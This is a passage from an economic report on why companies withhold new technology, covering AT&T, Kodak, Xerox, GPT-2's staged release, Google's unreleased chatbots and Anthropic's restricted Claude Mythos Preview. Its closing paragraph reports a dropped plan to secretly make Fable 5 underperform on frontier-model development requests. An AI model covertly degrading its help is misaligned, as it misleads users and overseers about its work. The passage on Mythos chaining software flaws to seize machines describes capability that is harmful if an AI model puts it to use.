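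The incumbent benefits from patenting the technology even if it never sells the new product, because it keeps its 100 instead of falling to 40. That gain of 60 is still more than the entrant could offer. Gilbert and Newbery's model therefore explains why a firm might pay for an invention that it neither uses nor licenses to others.

Their argument holds only if the incumbent can shut the entrant out and both sides know what the race will produce. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that the replacement effect can dominate again when nobody knows who will succeed or when. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until the invention arrives, so it has less reason to hurry than the entrant.

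AT&T is the closest to Arrow's secure incumbent, because it believed the new product would damage the old one and it could keep entrants off its network. Kodak faced entrants from the start. It could use its patents to make them pay but not to keep them out, because there were many ways to build a digital camera. Xerox's Alto fits neither theory well, since it wouldn't have replaced the company's copiers. The laser printer fits better, because it added to the profits from Xerox's existing business and Xerox did sell it.

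### Shelved technology that nobody remembers

These three cases are famous because other companies eventually succeeded with the technology. Suppose firms shelve 100 inventions, ten of which would have made money, and rivals later bring eight of those ten to market. Business historians will write about the eight, and the managers who shelved them will look foolish, even though shelving was the right commercial decision for 90 of the 100 inventions.

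Shelving is common, though hardly any cases become well known. Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (2007) surveyed the inventors of about 9,000 European patents for *Inventors and Invention Processes in Europe* and found that the owners had left more than a third of them unused. The owners held roughly half of the unused patents to block competitors.

A fairer comparison would include the companies that released the same technologies early, some of which did badly. The American Telegraphone Company sold Poulsen's recorder but went bankrupt in 1920. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* estimates that it sold no more than 170 wire machines in total. The Star and the Lisa were the first computers of their kind on general sale, and both failed. AT&T itself launched a commercial video telephone service, Picturephone, in 1970 after years of development, but hardly anyone subscribed.

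The selection also distorts the evidence on whether withholding a technology is futile. Every famous case includes a rival, because outsiders would have no way of knowing about a valuable technology that one firm shelved and nobody else developed. The lags of roughly ten to 17 years in these cases therefore cover only technologies that eventually reached the market, and we can't use them to estimate how often a withheld technology stays off the market.

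### Google's chips

Some firms keep a technology to themselves because they can earn more by using it than by selling it. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip it designed to run neural networks, is an example. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers to handle the speech recognition. Google started using its first TPUs in 2015, revealed them in 2016, and began renting them to outside customers in 2018.

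Jouppi, Young and colleagues at Google reported in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that the first TPU ran the company's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as comparable processors of the time. Nvidia, which sold the chips most other companies used, replied that its newer products did better, so Google's technical lead may have been short. But the TPU had already saved Google a good deal of spending on data centers, and Google had given up little by keeping it in-house, because in 2015 few outside customers had the software or the need for such a chip. Google later rented out TPUs, and Anthropic became one of the largest customers.

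In terms of the calculation at the start of this report, Google gained more from using its chips internally than it lost in sales. Researchers who discuss labs keeping a model for AI research expect them to make the same calculation. But search advertising covered Google's costs while it kept the chips to itself. A lab that depends on selling access to its models would have to find that money elsewhere.

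### What carries over to AI labs

The AT&T case best shows when withholding technology is futile, because the company held back two products based on the same technology, with different results. AT&T could delay the answering machine for about 15 years because it had to connect to AT&T's network. The tape recorder didn't need the network, and German engineers had a better one within about a year. An AI lab is in the same position as AT&T with the tape recorder, since it can't stop a rival from training a comparable model and no patent gives it that power. If the lab demonstrates or describes what its unreleased model can do, it will probably lose the advantage of secrecy too, because rivals will then know what is worth attempting.

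Kodak and Xerox didn't give up many sales at first, because Sasson's camera was 15 years away from being a product and the Alto was far too expensive for its market. An AI lab can put a finished model on its existing API almost immediately, so it starts losing sales as soon as it decides to wait.

According to Recording History, AT&T's executives talked about callers' privacy, but the ban also protected the company's revenue. It is hard to separate the stated reason from the commercial one, as it is with labs that restrict a model for safety. But these firms were mainly weighing their own profits, so we can't learn from their histories whether a delay is worth its cost when the product might injure people who never bought it.

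AI labs differ from these companies mainly in having less of an old business to protect. AT&T had telephone calls and Kodak had film, but most labs have only their previous models, which customers soon abandon for better ones. Google is a partial exception, since it had a search business to protect when it kept its early chatbots from the public. Suppose the incumbent in the table is a lab whose current model earns 100, and that it has already paid to train the next one. Withholding the new model costs it 20 if nobody else releases anything comparable, and 80 if a rival does. The replacement effect therefore keeps the cost of waiting low only while competitors wait too.

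## GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any passage of text a user gives it, but withheld the full version for almost nine months because it feared misuse. Commentators recalled the episode in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders published a copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original, so we can learn a fair amount from the case about whether withholding is futile. We can learn very little about its commercial cost, because OpenAI had no product on sale when it announced the model.

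### The staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It built the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published them one by one as open-weight models.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% |
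| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the episode.

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. So the plan didn't necessarily fail just because somebody copied GPT-2.

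In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, leaving time between model sizes to study the effects of each. It shared the two largest models with selected partners in AI and security. It published the second size partly because it believed many others could already train something similar. It said it had also considered when other groups were likely to replicate the models, so rivals were influencing the schedule within three months.

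By August, four research institutions were studying the larger models. Cornell University researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the samples, so the experiment measured a human working with the model. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the half-size model in the same post. OpenAI's monitoring had found no attempts at malicious use and several helpful applications, such as code completion, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

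ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model in November. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the half-size model's 6.72, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more willing to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

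### How outsiders caught up

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that training such a model in a month would take 80 graphics processors and about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected another organization to need at least a couple of months to replicate the model.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size. According to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it and used a large amount of free computing from Google. He planned to publish the model on July 1 but changed his mind after discussing it with others.

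Leahy's model was also much weaker than GPT-2. Researchers compare such models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47, according to his *Addendum*. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but OpenAI's paper left out some training details that he had to guess.

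Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own version of GPT-2 at the full 1.5 billion parameters on August 22, two days after OpenAI released the half-size model. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They adapted the code of another language model, Grover, and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, which Google covered with free credits.

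Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model had "similar perplexities over most datasets" to the original. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that their figures suggested the copy was slightly less powerful, but that nobody had had time to test it properly. The evidence that the copy came close therefore comes mainly from its makers' own measurements. Such measurements deserve some caution, as Leahy had made errors in his first evaluation of his own model and learned how weak it was only with OpenAI's help.

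If the Brown model is comparable to GPT-2, a rival took a little over six months from OpenAI's announcement to catch up. The lag was slightly longer measured from the end of GPT-2's training, a date OpenAI didn't give. The Brown model came out about two and a half months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

Other groups had the capability earlier but chose not to publish it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced Grover in May, about three and a half months after GPT-2, and held back its larger versions. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, HAIM. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same type. Larger models soon followed. Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, in September,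 and Google released T5, with up to 11 billion, in October.

OpenAI got its six months partly because these groups cooperated, and such cooperation is fragile. Suppose six groups have a copy and each is 90 percent likely to keep it private. If they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it private is only 53 percent.

OpenAI's releases also made it easier for others to justify publishing. Gokaslan and Cohen cited OpenAI's finding that the half-size model was roughly as good as the full one at producing fake news, and concluded that their copy would add little danger. Before publishing, they wrote to the lead author of the GPT-2 paper instead of the address OpenAI had set up for such discussions, and got no reply.

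OpenAI used the delay for research and discussion, as it had said it wanted to. Whether the delay prevented any harm is unknown. OpenAI found no serious misuse of the smaller models while it was withholding the full one, and models from later developers soon made it impossible to isolate GPT-2's effect.

### No sales to lose

OpenAI lost almost no profit by withholding GPT-2, because the alternative was to give the weights away. It only began selling access to its models in 2020, so it had no customers who could leave for a rival. It spent staff time on the staged release and lost some goodwill among researchers, but neither loss was comparable to giving up a product's revenue.

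OpenAI needed investors. On July 22, 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which was still withholding the two largest versions of GPT-2. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its computing costs but would change its focus. It intended instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing that technology to market. Microsoft would also be its exclusive cloud provider. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) contrasted the deal with the founders' original ideals.

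Microsoft's investment shows that withholding a model didn't stop OpenAI from raising a large sum, but it doesn't show that Microsoft approved of the decision or cared about it. Microsoft might have invested as much if OpenAI had published everything in February. A company that hopes to license a lab's technology has a reason to prefer that the lab not give it away, so in this case caution about misuse also served the investor's interests.

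### Publicity or rehearsal

Many academics who worked on language reacted badly to the announcement. According to Howard, they complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and didn't deserve press coverage, and that OpenAI was withholding it only to generate media hype. Howard granted that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, but he thought the coverage was justified because OpenAI had shown people outside the field what such models could do. He was undecided on whether OpenAI should release the model.

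OpenAI got publicity, and its handling of the press contributed to the alarm. According to The Next Web, half of its email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and its representatives said they were more concerned about text generators as a class. The headlines were about one model that was too dangerous to release. This doesn't settle OpenAI's motives, since a sincere warning would have attracted the same attention. But the public admissions of doubt and the months of work with outside researchers fit the sincere explanation better, since a lab that only wanted headlines already had them by the end of February.

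A more serious criticism is that withholding the model hindered defenders more than abusers. Howard thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily spend $100,000 on its own model, while small organizations that might build defenses could not. Cohen similarly told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

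OpenAI's results partly support Cohen, because detectors became more accurate when it trained them on the output of larger models. But researchers didn't need the weights for that, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the full one. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without other evidence. Earlier access to the weights would therefore probably not have solved the detection problem. Howard's point is harder to answer, because the delay could have stopped mainly casual abusers such as spammers, and they had the half-size model from August.

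The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media was easier to produce than ever and people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little in GPT-2's case because the work was so easy to replicate, but agreed that it might set a useful precedent.

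The best argument for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is that the company learned from it at little cost. OpenAI found that other labs would sometimes follow its example and that it needed better ways for them to get in touch. It concluded that staged release and sharing with partners should be part of responsible publication. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed improving on this by having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors needn't worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

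With GPT-2, OpenAI never faced the hardest choice, between caution and revenue, so the episode is weak evidence of what a lab will do when a delay would lose it customers. It may also have made later warnings less believable, because GPT-2 soon looked harmless. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark, by then at Anthropic, looking back on the decision that year. He compared forecasting AI risks to timing a financial market, since someone can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

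### Why it was easy to copy

Gokaslan and Cohen had no previous experience with language models. They could rely on OpenAI's paper for the design, on public web pages for data and on Grover's code for most of the training setup. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, attributes their success to this combination of OpenAI's disclosures and open-source tools. They also knew in advance that the method worked. The students could afford the $50,000 of computing because Google paid for it.

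The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold in seven years. According to Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, put the original training cost at about $43,000 and reported matching GPT-2's performance for about $73 in January 2026.

Copying a frontier model is harder. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. That is about 2,000 times the estimated cost of the Brown replication. Frontier labs also disclose much less about their data and methods than OpenAI did in 2019, so a rival that can't use distillation has to work out more for itself.

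A leak can let rivals use a model without paying to train one. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it on the company's own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

We therefore can't assume that rivals would take six months to match a frontier model withheld in 2026, as they did with GPT-2. The rivals who matter now are companies and governments with billions to spend, and they are far fewer than the groups that could afford $50,000 of computing in 2019.

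## Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google began keeping chatbots from the public a few months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, but unlike OpenAI, it had a product to protect, the world's most profitable search engine. It built two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, turned down its own researchers' requests to release them, and changed its mind only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, then a small startup, also had an unreleased chatbot that year.

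### Meena and LaMDA

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google described it publicly on January 28, 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reports that Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 8.5 times as much text.

The team compared Meena with other chatbots by collecting about 100 conversations with each. Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the score was the average of the two percentages. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) shows why both measures were needed. A program that answered only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35. Meena scored 79 and people scored 86. Mitsuku, a prize-winning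 chatbot, scored 56, MIT Technology Review reported.

These scores show that Meena was good at small talk, but they are weaker evidence that it was reliable. Raters were supposed to fail a reply that was factually wrong, but they relied on common sense to judge this, and the team left a separate measure of factuality to later work. Google decided against a public demo, citing safety and bias. It said it might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months, but it never did.

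Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind nearly all modern language models), later joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. On May 18, 2021, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai presented two conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. He called it "still early research", SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. Google published a technical paper, *LaMDA* (2022), the following January. By then LaMDA could consult outside sources, which Google hoped would make its answers verifiable, according to The Decoder.

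Some members of the public could try LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, but only in a very limited form. In October 2022, Google (2022) described an app with three demos. In the first, the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to explore it in imagination. The second broke a goal into tasks, and the third talked only about dogs.

People disagree about how far ahead Google was. Mustafa Suleyman, whose help the LaMDA paper acknowledges, later called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He was running Microsoft's AI division by then. But when Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in March 2023, it ran on a small version of LaMDA, and many reviewers found it weaker than ChatGPT. Google switched Bard to a different model within two months. OpenAI had also been selling access to a large language model, GPT-3, since 2020. The 18 months between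 LaMDA's debut and ChatGPT are therefore a poor measure of how far rivals lagged behind Google. Google had an impressive chatbot early, but probably not a product as useful as ChatGPT.

### Why Google refused

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* gives the fullest account of the internal argument. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said that the Meena team would have accepted a limited release like GPT-2's, but that Google's leaders thought the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness.

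The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but Google still wouldn't release a demo. Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but didn't promise that they could release anything. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which lets people talk to chatbots playing well-known figures.

Google nearly released a chatbot in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer there. He said the company dropped the plan after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused an internal controversy. Google later fired him, and he is the only source for this account.

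Accuracy was a problem. People who used tools built on LaMDA told Fox Business that it sometimes invented restaurants when they asked for recommendations. Google also worried about its reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler, and Google had already had a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had written about the risks of language models. At a staff meeting after ChatGPT's launch, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur, which cites CNBC.

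The third reason, another example of Arrow's replacement effect, was that a chatbot could reduce Google's income from advertising, which supplied more than 80 percent of its revenue. Amr Awadallah, a former employee, told the reporters Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer straight away "won't click on any ads".

It is hard to tell how much advertising mattered in Google's decision to withhold its chatbots. Google gave safety and bias as its reasons in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, so it didn't invent them after ChatGPT's release. The evidence for the advertising motive comes mainly from outsiders and from current and former employees, who told Fox Business that executives feared a bad demo might hurt the search business. That is a slightly different worry from chatbots replacing search. Google also has a commercial reason to care about accuracy, because most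 of its revenue depends on people trusting its answers.

### ChatGPT and the hurried launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Grant and Metz reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Pichai redirected several groups, and Google moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to work on new AI products ahead of a conference planned for May.

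Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the error on February 8, shortly before a Google event in Paris where the company gave no details of how or when it would add Bard to its main search service. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.

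Google's employees were unhappy too. Mollman (2023) reports that they questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a March meeting, after a demonstration some found "demoralizing".

Google hadn't solved the problems it had given as reasons for waiting. It told Fox Business that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement, which a rival's product had created. Google stood to lose little business by waiting while nobody else offered a good chatbot, but much more once OpenAI did. This is the clearest evidence in the case that a lab's standards for release can depend on what its competitors do.

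### What the $100 billion measured

The fall in Alphabet's shares, which people often cite as the cost of Google's caution, reflects how much investors' expectations changed. A share price already includes the losses they expect. Suppose investors think a delay has a 50 percent chance of costing a company $200 billion. They will already have taken $100 billion off its value. If a bad product launch raises the chance to 75 percent, the value falls by another $50 billion, a quarter of the possible loss. If they had been certain of the loss beforehand, the launch wouldn't have changed the value.

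Investors had known about ChatGPT for ten weeks by the day of the Paris event. Alphabet's shares had risen 15 percent in 2023 by the day before, while ChatGPT was gaining users quickly. On the day of the event they fell by as much as 9 percent, which still left them almost 5 percent above where they had started the year. Investors may have underestimated ChatGPT until February, or good news about other parts of the business may have hidden their concern. Either way, the one-day fall doesn't measure the cost of keeping Meena and LaMDA off the market for three years.

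It is also unclear which news caused the fall. Within about a day, investors learned of the error and saw an unimpressive event, while still absorbing Microsoft's announcement. Much of this was bad news about how Google had ended its delay, so a company that waited longer and then launched a better product might not have suffered the same fall. The $100 billion was a drop in market value, not a loss of cash, and the shares had recovered by May.

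Alphabet's shares also fell after its October 2026 results, dropping about 11 percent in after-hours trading even though revenue had grown by 25 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. The company reported earnings of $2.12 a share, below the $2.99 analysts had expected.

### The Claude that Anthropic didn't release

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing Claude internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

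In a podcast interview NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said he had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. That was his main reason for waiting, rather than any danger from Claude itself. Once somebody else had started the race, Anthropic saw no reason to keep waiting. He thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months.

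That gain is uncertain. OpenAI's leaders reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Claude's existence contributed to the race even though Anthropic kept it private. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, but it was "not totally clear-cut".

By 2026 he was more definite about the cost, calling the decision "very commercially expensive" and saying that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo puts the likely cost at billions of dollars but doesn't show a calculation. No company was earning billions from chatbots in the winter of 2022, so nearly all of that sum would have to be later revenue and investment that Anthropic might have gained by being first.

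The estimate also assumes that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. OpenAI had Microsoft's data centers to serve a sudden crowd of users, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic, with 50 people, could have coped. Waiting did bring Anthropic some benefit. Perrigo writes that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money, and that kind of reputation can help a lab recruit staff and get governments to listen. Anthropic also has an interest in telling the story this way, since it presents itself to customers as the safer choice.

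Amodei compared his decision to a prisoner's dilemma. For part of 2022, Google and Anthropic were both holding back chatbots, without an agreement to do so. Neither could stop OpenAI from releasing one, and both released their own within months of ChatGPT's launch.

### Google's recovery

Google took nearly three years to regain a clear claim to the best model. In December 2023 it began replacing the technology behind Bard with a new family of models, Gemini, and two months later it renamed the chatbot Gemini too. In 2024 it rehired Shazeer and De Freitas in a deal that also licensed their startup's technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion. Although that price covered more than rehiring the two men, it is one of the few costs of the refusals that anyone has put a figure on.

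Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on many standard tests. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", as Google had done three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping tools. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within days.

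Gemini's audience had already been growing fast. IBTimes Australia's *Google's Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Users, Becoming Fastest-Growing Product Ever* reports 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 650 million in October, 750 million in February 2026 and 1 billion in August. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in February 2026. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini that month was larger than the two figures suggest. Google didn't disclose how many Gemini users pay.

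The damage to search that people predicted in 2022 hadn't appeared by late 2026. Search revenue rose 12 percent in the third quarter, to $63.35 billion, and the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). There were some signs of slowing, as clicks on Google's ads grew 8 percent in the quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months of the year, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Search might also have grown faster without chatbots.

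### Cash, chips and distribution

Google had enough money to survive a mistake that might have ruined a smaller company. Alphabet generated $42.3 billion in cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. At that rate, it takes about ten months to generate as much cash as Anthropic had raised from investors up to June. Search advertising paid for Google's AI research while Bard was losing to ChatGPT, so Google never had to persuade investors to fund its recovery.

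Google also had its own chips, called TPUs. It trains and runs Gemini on them, which spares it much of the premium that other labs pay Nvidia. TPU sales to other companies helped its cloud revenue double over the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion.

Distribution probably contributed most to Gemini's user numbers. Google could put Gemini in front of people who already used Android phones, Chrome and its search engine, whereas a startup has to win over each user separately. This makes Gemini's billion users weaker evidence of quality than the same number would be for ChatGPT. But Bard had the same distribution in 2023 and didn't catch up, so Google also needed better models.

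Even Google's resources have limits. The company spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operations brought in, and it raised money by selling bonds and shares. Rijo puts its outstanding commitments at $1.08 trillion. A three-year delay might be harder to survive now because keeping up costs much more than it did in 2020.

Anthropic recovered without any of these advantages. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* describes how it won over large companies, many of which came to prefer Claude to ChatGPT. These businesses could compare models on their own work, so ChatGPT's early popularity mattered less to them. But Anthropic still depended on tech giants, including Google and Amazon, for investment and computing. So a startup can recover from withholding a model, but it needs someone to fund the recovery and may have to settle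 for different customers from the ones it lost.

Google's main lasting loss is the chance to be the company people associate with chatbots. Withholding Meena and LaMDA left that chance to OpenAI, which used the resulting revenue and investment to become a far stronger competitor. Google might have missed the chance anyway, since an unreliable chatbot released in 2021 could have failed as publicly as Tay did. The other losses were mostly temporary. Google's shares recovered, search kept growing, the two researchers returned and its models caught up.

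Google is withholding models again. In October 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which has advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and said a group of trusted defenders would be offered it first.

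## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic had no customers to lose when it held back the first Claude in 2022. By April 2026, more than 1,000 businesses were each paying it at an annual rate of over $1 million, and it again decided not to sell its best model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave selected organizations access on April 7. Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, went on general sale on June 9, but three days later a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. Customers regained access on July 1.

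### Project Glasswing

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was too good at breaking into software. It could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, and write code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

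People who maintain software can use the same skills to repair it, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The launch partners were 11 outside organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

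Anthropic offered these organizations up to $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That was five times the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the end of May. At its April run rate, Anthropic took in about $82 million a day, so even at full price the credits were worth little more than a day's revenue.

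Anthropic made the decision voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous models, didn't require it, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which documents the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic was mainly concerned about cybersecurity, and judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

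Anthropic had no plan to sell Mythos Preview, but it wanted to sell models of the same class before long, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. It said it would test the safeguards first on a weaker Opus model. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic continued to restrict access to its Mythos models after Fable 5 came out. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, and Mythos 5.2 is still available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

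### Danger, capacity, copying or publicity

Outsiders have proposed several other reasons for the restriction, any of which could be true alongside the safety reason.

The safety explanation has the most concrete evidence, because anyone can inspect the flaws that developers have now fixed. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi defended the decision on these grounds, arguing that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into nearly all important software, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution. Anthropic's later staffing changes also fit its stated reason. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

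Skeptics suspected that Anthropic withheld the model because it didn't have enough chips to serve it. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported in May that this accusation was growing louder as Anthropic's services became less reliable. Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety. This is a slightly stronger claim than it made in the system card, where it attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cyber capabilities.

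There is good evidence that capacity was short. On April 6, the day before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) signed a large deal for Google's chips, but it didn't expect the first of them to come online until 2027. Two weeks later it tested removing Claude Code, its popular programming tool, from the $20 subscription for some users. By the end of May it had also agreed to use chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centers and to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. It released Fable 5 within the next two weeks. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that these deals made the release possible.

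A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain the restriction. If capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold limited access at a high price to any buyer. It did charge a high price, but it also forbade partners to use the model for anything except cybersecurity, and a company that was only rationing computing would have had little reason to do that. The shortage may have made the decision easier by reducing the sales Anthropic gave up.

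Anthropic may also have wanted to stop rivals from copying the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-weight developers, mostly Chinese, distill soon after release and offer for much less. Anthropic was clearly worried about this by June, since *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts related to distillation. Anthropic had planned to secretly make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It soon dropped the plan and agreed to hand such requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

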